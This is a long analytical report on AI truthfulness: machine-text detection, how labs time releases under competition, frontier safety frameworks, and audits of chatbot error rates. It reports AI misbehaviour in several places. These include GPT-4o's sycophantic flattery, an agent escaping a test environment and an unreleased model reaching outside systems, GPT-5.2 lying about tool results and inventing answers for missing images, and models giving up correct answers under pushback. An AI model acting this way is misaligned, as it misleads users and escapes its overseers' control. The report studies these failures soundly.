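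Recent tests suggest that models are still far from that point in their default style. Classifiers trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4%. The text was clearly distinguishable, so the older classifiers had learned the wrong signs rather than reached a mathematical limit. More capable general-purpose models have also been better at recognising machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues' argument has more support when models imitate particular authors, since a few samples of someone's writing made detection noticeably worse.

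### Estimating how much text machines write

Detectors are most useful for estimating the share of machine text in a large collection, because a researcher can correct the total without knowing which individual flags are wrong. In the earlier example where 1% of texts were machine-written, the detector flagged 1.89%, almost twice the true share. The correction is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

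which gives (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1%.

Two detectors can also flag similar shares of a collection while disagreeing about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as machine-written and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero flagged 392 of the first group and 10 of the second. At those rates, if Pangram flagged 9% of a large collection, GPTZero would flag 8.9%, but about a fifth of the articles it flagged would be ones Pangram had labelled as human.

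Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more detailed correction to 5.1 million web pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two detectors that make different kinds of errors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram. They found each detector's false positive rate by running it on pages from before 2022, when language models wrote almost no web text, and counting every flag as an error.

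The researchers set the open Pangram model to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. Repeated site templates seem to have caused many of these flags. As a check, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 old pages, and it flagged only two.

About 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to a corrected estimate with an uncertainty interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The estimated share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on government and university sites.

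The detection rates are the weaker part of the estimate. The researchers took them from labelled collections of text written by models from 2025 or earlier. The open Pangram model caught only 36% of the machine text in other languages. If the detectors miss more of what newer models write, as Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest they might, the true share is higher than 24%.

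## Deciding when to release under commercial pressure

How well safeguards work for a new model depends partly on when the developer releases it. Developers mostly set that date themselves, weighing incomplete test results against what they could lose by waiting. They can fix only some faults after release.

### From candidate model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates in the spring of 2025. Staff tested each candidate model on questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and experienced model designers spent time talking to it. Staff tested safety mainly by checking for harm that a malicious user could cause. For the most capable models, they also tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new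 version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The safety tests among these could stop a release, but OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, so a model could do worse on them and still be released.

The people with the power to stop a release generally work for the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, then advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate.

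After a release, a company can change the system prompt within hours or restore the previous model in about a day. Neither step helps people who have already acted on a false answer. Some faults are also harder to fix. A new prompt may make a model flatter users less, but it can't teach the model thousands of birthdays it never learned.

### Whether the release frameworks cover truthfulness

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework for deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of these versions makes factual accuracy a condition of release.

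| Framework | Risks it covers | Where honesty comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A model's ability to deceive counts towards the risk of losing control of it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Evidence that models don't tend to deceive users can support the case that they won't commit sabotage |
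| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | A model's ability to get around basic oversight triggers further assessment |

The conditions for dangerous capabilities are much firmer. OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk. If a model reaches none of these thresholds, Google treats its risk as acceptable under the framework. A weak model that constantly made up facts could therefore pass, although Google also applies other policies outside this framework.

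Ordinary falsehoods fit poorly within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. If wrong tax advice cost a million people $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion but might not count, because they would come from a million separate conversations.

Harmful manipulation is the category closest to spreading falsehoods, since it includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing the model beforehand.

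Anthropic's framework comes closest to requiring honesty. Under it, a developer would probably need evidence, among other things, that its models don't tend to deceive users before relying on them in high-stakes settings. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The recommendation is also meant to prevent sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 despite its lower MASK score is consistent with that narrow purpose.

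There are good reasons to keep these frameworks narrow. Anthropic says that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that the company handles other concerns elsewhere. A single accuracy threshold would also be hard to set, because the right balance between errors and abstentions depends on how the model is used. Still, a company could publish a less ambitious rule, such as not releasing an updated model that makes more false claims about its own work than the one it replaces. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have to be to delay a launch.

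### Why competition favours an early release

Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $10 million in sales and prevent $30 million of harm from false answers. The delay is worthwhile for society. But if only a fifth of the harm, $6 million, would fall on the company through refunds, lost customers and lawsuits, the company earns more by releasing the model now.

A rival can make waiting more expensive. If customers would switch to the rival and stay, the same month's delay might cost the company $40 million, giving it a financial reason to release the model even if it had to pay for all the harm. Much of that money would go to the rival, so the delay could still be worthwhile for society.

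In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely when e is 0, and regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

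Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The second team can overtake by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff is then almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is larger than 1, the limit is 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the limit is 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster at that limit rises from 50% to 75%.

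Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't calculate exactly how much safety it has to give up to win.

The model assumes one race, one winner and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. But chatbot companies share a market, release models repeatedly and can correct some mistakes. The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage, whereas a more accurate chatbot may attract customers. It helps explain why a company might test less as its lead shrinks, but its numbers don't apply to false answers. It may also underestimate the risk of false answers, because the winner in the model suffers from its own disaster, while much of the harm from a false answer falls on other people.

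### How rivals enter the release rules

The companies' own rules show the same pressure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It replaced this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

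Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts only until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This closely resembles the racing model, in which a larger lead allows more safety.

OpenAI and Google also take rivals' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, so that it could release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The Decoder reported that any such relaxation must not increase the overall level of risk. Google's framework lets reviewers consider whether equally capable models with few protections are already available, in which case Google's own release would add little risk.

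This reasoning can be sound for a single release, since withholding a dangerous capability may achieve little if it is already freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, each release gives other developers a reason to release too. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report when the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision.

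These rules concern severe risks, so they are only indirect evidence about truthfulness. Companies also have an interest in blaming competition for choices they would have made anyway. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, also describes benefits of competition, including faster progress, more choice for users and less concentration of power.

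### Reports of shorter testing

Press reports offer more direct evidence that OpenAI tested some models quickly. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its planned May launch. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside testers had been getting days to assess the latest models, down from several months. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI responded to the second report by saying it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

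A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Software can now complete tests in hours that once took people weeks, and OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated tests with slower, more detailed reviews. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. The newspaper reports also covered safety testing in general, so they don't show how much time OpenAI spent on factual accuracy.

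### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a better documented case, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was far too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

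The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no specific test to support this. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The company therefore had to choose between good scores and a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

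The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it partly relied on the same signal as the training. A model that training has made more agreeable also tends to get more thumbs up in the test. A test of whether the model corrected users' mistakes would have been more independent.

The episode shows that a company can favour what users enjoy over signs that a model is misleading them. User approval also has commercial value. The episode isn't evidence that a race caused the release, because OpenAI's accounts don't mention a deadline or a competing launch.

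The quick reversal supports the argument for releasing models and correcting them in use. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days, after its tests had missed it. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a short release could affect many of them. Sycophancy was also easy to notice across many conversations. An occasional wrong drug dose might not produce any complaints, because the people who received it would complain only if they knew it was wrong.

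After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was imprecise and the A/B test looked good. This is the clearest commitment to truthfulness from any of the three companies. But OpenAI's later governance framework does not include it, and none of the seven main points in OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra concerns factual accuracy. The company may still apply the rule internally, but outsiders cannot check because neither document gives an error rate that would stop a release.

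GPT-6 Astra also provides an example of a binding rule. Because the model could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and paused any internal work that did not meet the new safeguards.

### Releases and corrected system cards in 2026

New models arrived quickly in the second half of 2026. The table gives some of the main releases since June.

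| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 12 | Meta | Muse Wonder |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Google published its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, and by the end of November OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. That gap limited how long outsiders could study Fable 5 while it was still Anthropic's newest model. A research group that needed three months to test it would have finished after Anthropic replaced it. The gap doesn't measure how long Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, since a developer can test one model while selling another.

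The companies can also release models faster than they report on them. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, so a model can be released and become outdated between two reports. It promises a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, but regards an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

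OpenAI revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra several times after publishing it on September 3. On September 9, it added the caution about its alignment tests and revised the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored. In that section, it removed a chart to reduce confusion and added examples of the reasoning it had flagged. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier evaluation had been misconfigured. It also noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added results from the new versions.

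OpenAI may have released the model before it finished testing. The health scores were wrong for 19 days, and a hospital comparing models during that time could have relied on them. The changes to the alignment tests also suggest that OpenAI was still improving its methods after launch.

The other reading is that OpenAI corrected itself openly. It gave a date and a reason for each change, when it could have replaced the figures without comment. Mistakes are likely in a long technical document no matter how long a company waits. A rule that discouraged corrections would make system cards less reliable.

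Both readings can be true. The corrected health scores are evidence of a mistake in testing, but not necessarily of haste, because a misconfigured test can go unnoticed for months. The change log doesn't include the old scores or show whether the new ones are higher or lower, so readers can't judge whether the mistake might have affected the decision to release.

### Pressure to wait

Some commercial pressure favours accuracy. A business customer that has to pay for a model's errors has reason to test several models and buy the most reliable one. This pressure works best when customers can measure mistakes, which someone who asks a chatbot an occasional medical question usually can't do.

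Lawsuits over false statements can also make errors more expensive. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The award was small, and it fell on the company using the chatbot. Developers have had some success defending themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot could make mistakes. If a warning is enough to avoid liability, a developer has less reason to pay for better accuracy.

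OpenAI's recent pauses concerned security and control rather than truthfulness. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause.

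During the second pause, the company proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases (detailed arguments supported by evidence) as a goal. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. Investigating deception could reveal something about a model's honesty, but a safety case of this kind doesn't require the model's answers to be accurate.

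Outside scrutiny is increasing too. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The assessments could cover honesty, though not necessarily factual accuracy. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

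Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The agreement is voluntary and concerns safety in general, so those standards may determine whether the auditors examine truthfulness.

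In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent AI development from running out of control. A company could still sell the stronger model immediately. The wait might help truthfulness indirectly by lengthening the time between generations, which would give outside testers longer to study each one.

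Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity. This would be a poor guide to truthfulness because a model can predict a popular misconception as accurately as a fact.

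## Auditing the answers people receive

Tests before release use the developer's questions and settings. People who use the product ask different questions, sometimes get a smaller model, and may have web search on or off. An audit of a product in use estimates how often the answers they receive are wrong. The auditor samples real conversations or puts questions to the product, then checks the answers against evidence. The error rate for the same model can change tenfold depending on what the auditor asks and counts.

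### Choices that change the result

A random sample of real questions shows what an average user experiences but is an inefficient way to find faults. If 1% of answers are wrong, 300 answers will contain about three errors, too few to show what kinds of question cause trouble. Even if an auditor finds no errors in 300 answers, the true rate could be about 1%. Auditors who want to find weaknesses therefore choose harder questions, so the error rates they measure no longer describe ordinary use.

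The auditor also needs to know which model produced each answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and switched users to smaller versions once they reached their usage limits. Someone on a free plan and someone on a paid plan could therefore ask the same question and get answers from different models. An audit that used only a paid account would miss some of the answers the public receives.

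Search can matter even more. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* report how its models did on requests for biographies. Without browsing, the share of false claims rose from 1.0% to 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, and from 5.7% to 24.2% for the older o3. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many companies that build on OpenAI's models don't use it, so they can't assume their customers will see ChatGPT's error rate.

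An auditor can measure the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. Suppose a model makes ten claims per answer, and each has a 4% chance of being false. If errors are independent, about 33.5% of its answers contain an error. Suppose a newer model has a 3% error rate per claim but makes 13 claims per answer, so about 32.7% of its answers contain an error. The error rate per claim has fallen by a quarter, but a user is almost as likely as before to receive an answer that contains an error.

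### How OpenAI checks typical answers

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used a language model with web access to check the responses for factual errors. The table gives the results with browsing on, from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
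|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main (the fast model) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the two error columns, the share of claims includes minor errors, while the share of responses counts only major ones. On these figures, gpt-5-thinking averaged about 7.5 claims per response and about 0.34 wrong claims per response. Up to a third of its responses could therefore have contained some error, even though fewer than one in 20 contained a major one. Whether the minor errors matter depends on the user, since a slightly wrong date may be harmless in a chat about history but not in a legal filing.

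The figures also depend on the grader. People who independently assessed the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is some reason to trust the grader, although OpenAI was judging its own tool.

The 75% agreement rate can't be used to correct the error rates in the table. If the comparison had used a random sample of claims, with the grader marking 4.5% as false and people disagreeing with it on 25%, people would have marked at least 20.5% as false. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than people did. The sample probably contained more doubtful claims than gpt-5-thinking normally produces, but OpenAI doesn't describe it.

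OpenAI repeated this kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, it made errors in fewer than 1% of claims in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, was more positive, reporting that responses with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran that comparison with search on and reasoning effort at the maximum, so someone using a faster setting may not see the same improvement. OpenAI also warned that the models it used to detect errors could make mistakes.

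Press coverage gave several error rates for GPT-5.2. Aigazine reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. In *GPT‑5.2*, stephenvantran (2025) relays an error rate of 10.9% from Mashable. The post says the rate was lower with browsing, so the 10.9% apparently applies without it. A buyer who saw only one of these numbers could think the model is almost flawless or that it is wrong about one time in nine.

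Results from different system cards aren't directly comparable either. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card reported errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for the same model. The rate for claims fell by three quarters while the rate for responses rose by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain this, so OpenAI probably also changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims.

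### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra differently. It took conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and had Astra answer instead. It then measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that favour speed over reasoning. It warns against reading these error rates as production rates, which it expects to be much lower.

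The test is useful because it focuses on mistakes that real people encountered and cared enough to report. But it can favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but not the same questions. If the test consists only of questions where users caught the older model making a mistake, the older model will fail most of them and the newer one few. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that any new model should get a small advantage of this kind. Using conversations from several earlier models, as OpenAI does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

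User reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the test can underrepresent the mistakes that people are least able to detect.

GPT-5.5's results on flagged conversations show the difference between counting claims and counting responses. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

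The choice of prompts can also change the measured improvement. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, but only 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged. Neither percentage shows how many errors remained. OpenAI was still using the flagged-conversation test in October 2026, when it published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra.

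### What outside auditors found

A developer can check a sample of its users' conversations, but it has a stake in the result. Outside auditors are more independent but seldom have access to real conversations, so they write their own questions, usually on subjects where a wrong answer could harm the public.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Of the more than 3,000 answers studied, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to Particle.news' *Studies Flag Ongoing Chatbot Errors as OpenAI Publishes Mental-Health Usage Data*. Citations were faulty or missing in 31% of answers, and chatbots repeatedly attributed material to reputable outlets that had not published it.

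The 45% therefore covers more than factual errors. An answer could report an election result correctly but link to the wrong article, and still have a significant problem. If the 31% with faulty citations are all among the 45%, at least 14% of answers had a significant problem of another kind. The broader standard is reasonable for news, because readers need to know who reported a claim and a broadcaster can lose trust over a story it never ran. But the 45% isn't comparable with OpenAI's error rates, which cover only factual errors.

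In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined whether chatbots give the same answer from one day to the next. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They manually assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

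Repeating questions can reveal errors that a single test would miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, an auditor who asks it once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, but one who asks it every day for ten weeks is almost certain to see the error. Repetition doesn't widen the range of subjects, though. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, all to the same 22 questions.

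Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several stated a single rule where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can be right for some users and wrong for others, so a grader who doesn't know where the user lives may accept it.

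In August, Full Fact (2026) published a separate analysis with a less favourable result. Its journalists asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online, and multiple models gave them misinformation. Some did so even after Full Fact had published a correction, so chatbots don't necessarily use the evidence available online. The two results are compatible because questions about fresh hoaxes test whether a model can handle a falsehood that may be more prominent online than its correction.

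### When users argue back

A model that gives a correct answer may abandon it when the user objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (November 2026) reports on a study of 15 models' answers about climate change, backed by UNESCO and University College London. Every model eventually gave up a correct answer under pressure. Accuracy fell to 33.8% on questions that required analysing climate policy.

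All 15 models abandoned correct answers when challenged, which shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often it causes errors. A model counts whether it gives in after one objection or ten. To estimate how many users are affected, an auditor would also need to know how often people argue with a correct answer and how long they persist.

A smaller study of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found large differences between them. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation when a conversation contained repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the final answer a user received depended on when the conversation ended.

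The study also shows that such conversations can be hard to score. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the most easily persuaded, mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Yet it was also one of four models that corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. Auditors need to include both mistaken and valid objections. Otherwise, a model could do well by never changing its answer or by always giving in, depending on which kind was left out.

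### Why the figures can't be averaged

The table puts some of these results side by side.

| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing, gpt-5-thinking | Claims with any factual error | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |
| EBU and BBC news questions | Answers with a significant problem | 45% |
| UNESCO and UCL climate policy questions | Accurate analysis | 33.8% |
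| UNESCO and UCL climate questions with pushback | Models that eventually gave up a correct answer | 15 of 15 |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they are shares of different things: claims, questions, answers and models. The tests also cover different products and subjects, and only some count a missing citation as a problem.

Even when two tests count the same thing, the average error rate depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong and 40% of hard ones, and 5% of its users' questions are hard. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. The simple average of the two rates, 21%, is more than five times too high. A company that looked only at the 2% rate would overlook the hard questions, which produce just over half of all the errors. A researcher who asks mostly hard questions will see a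 much higher error rate than someone who asks for recipes.

A new model can also deceive less often than its predecessor in typical use but more often on difficult tasks, as GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI had an automated monitor read the model's reasoning in a large sample of real conversations from a pre-release trial. The monitor found deception, such as lying about what a tool returned or making up a citation, in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. But on coding tasks that OpenAI had designed to be impossible, the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%.

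The increase was larger on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With a looser format, GPT-5.2's rate was 54%. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the model prioritizing the required format over stating that the image was missing.

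Both sets of results can be right if few ordinary conversations contain a missing image or an impossible task. For a company that uses the model to read thousands of scanned invoices and return only the total, the missing-image test is more relevant than the 1.6%. If a scan fails to upload, the company's software may receive an invented number. The production figure could also be too low, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can miss deception that leaves no trace there.

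### Whether readers catch the errors

High error rates would matter less if readers noticed the mistakes. Marvin Slepian, the Arizona study's senior author, told University of Arizona News that people increasingly recognise that the responsibility for noticing them has fallen to users. But a reader who asks a question because they don't know the answer has little to check the reply against.

People can also miss an error in a well-written answer. In sycophancy research by Sharma and colleagues, people sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with their views over a correct one.

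When a chatbot credits an invented claim to a broadcaster the reader trusts, as happened in the EBU and BBC study, the reader has more reason to believe the claim and less reason to check it. User ratings and complaints are therefore a poor substitute for checking answers against evidence.

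## Measuring whether safeguards lag behind deployment

A new model can err less often than the one it replaces while people receive more false answers in total, because more people are using it. A safeguard can also work well in tests but reach only a small part of what companies deploy. The table lists five measures of the lag.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error per answer | Wrong answers as a share of questions, for successive models on the same test | How many people use each model and what they ask |
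| Total false answers | Error per answer × number of answers | How serious each error is and whether anyone acts on it |
| Time to adoption | Time from a safeguard's invention to its use in a product | Safeguards that no company has adopted |
| Coverage | Answers the safeguard applies to, as a share of all answers | How many errors it catches in those answers |
| Regressions | Releases that do worse than their predecessors, as a share of all releases | How much worse they are, and any fault nobody tested for |

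### A year of AA-Omniscience scores

AA-Omniscience has about a year of results on error per answer, summarised as a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones). When the test began in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

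When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it scored 40, 7 points more than the previous leader. GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis ranking in September with 44, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by early December.

The test changed twice during this period. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgement. It reported that scores rose slightly across the tests it had updated. Fable 5 scored 40 in June and 43 on the August leaderboard, and the new grader is a likely reason for the difference. Three points is small compared with a rise of about 40, but it is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

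In October, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. Its methodology lists 3,000 questions for the new version, down from 6,000 in the original. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Scoring the same models on both sets is the cleanest way to link results from the two periods, and Artificial Analysis publishes such a comparison.

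Chance can't explain the rise either. With 3,000 questions, the sampling error on Fable 5.2's net score is about ±2.4 points, far smaller than the gain since September. It is still too large to separate the model's three best settings (67, 65 and 64) with confidence.

These scores describe the best model available at each date, which most people don't use. The test is in English and gives models no web search, whereas ChatGPT searches by default. Some scores also reflect more than one model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, its software sends the request to an older model, and this happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests when it tested Fable 5. The year's results are good evidence that leading models make fewer errors when answering hard questions from memory, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary user receives.

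### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more or by abstaining more often when it doesn't know. The two figures that Artificial Analysis reports make it possible to separate these effects, because

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor is the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly, and the second is how often it gives a wrong answer to those questions. More knowledge lowers the first factor, and less guessing lowers the second.

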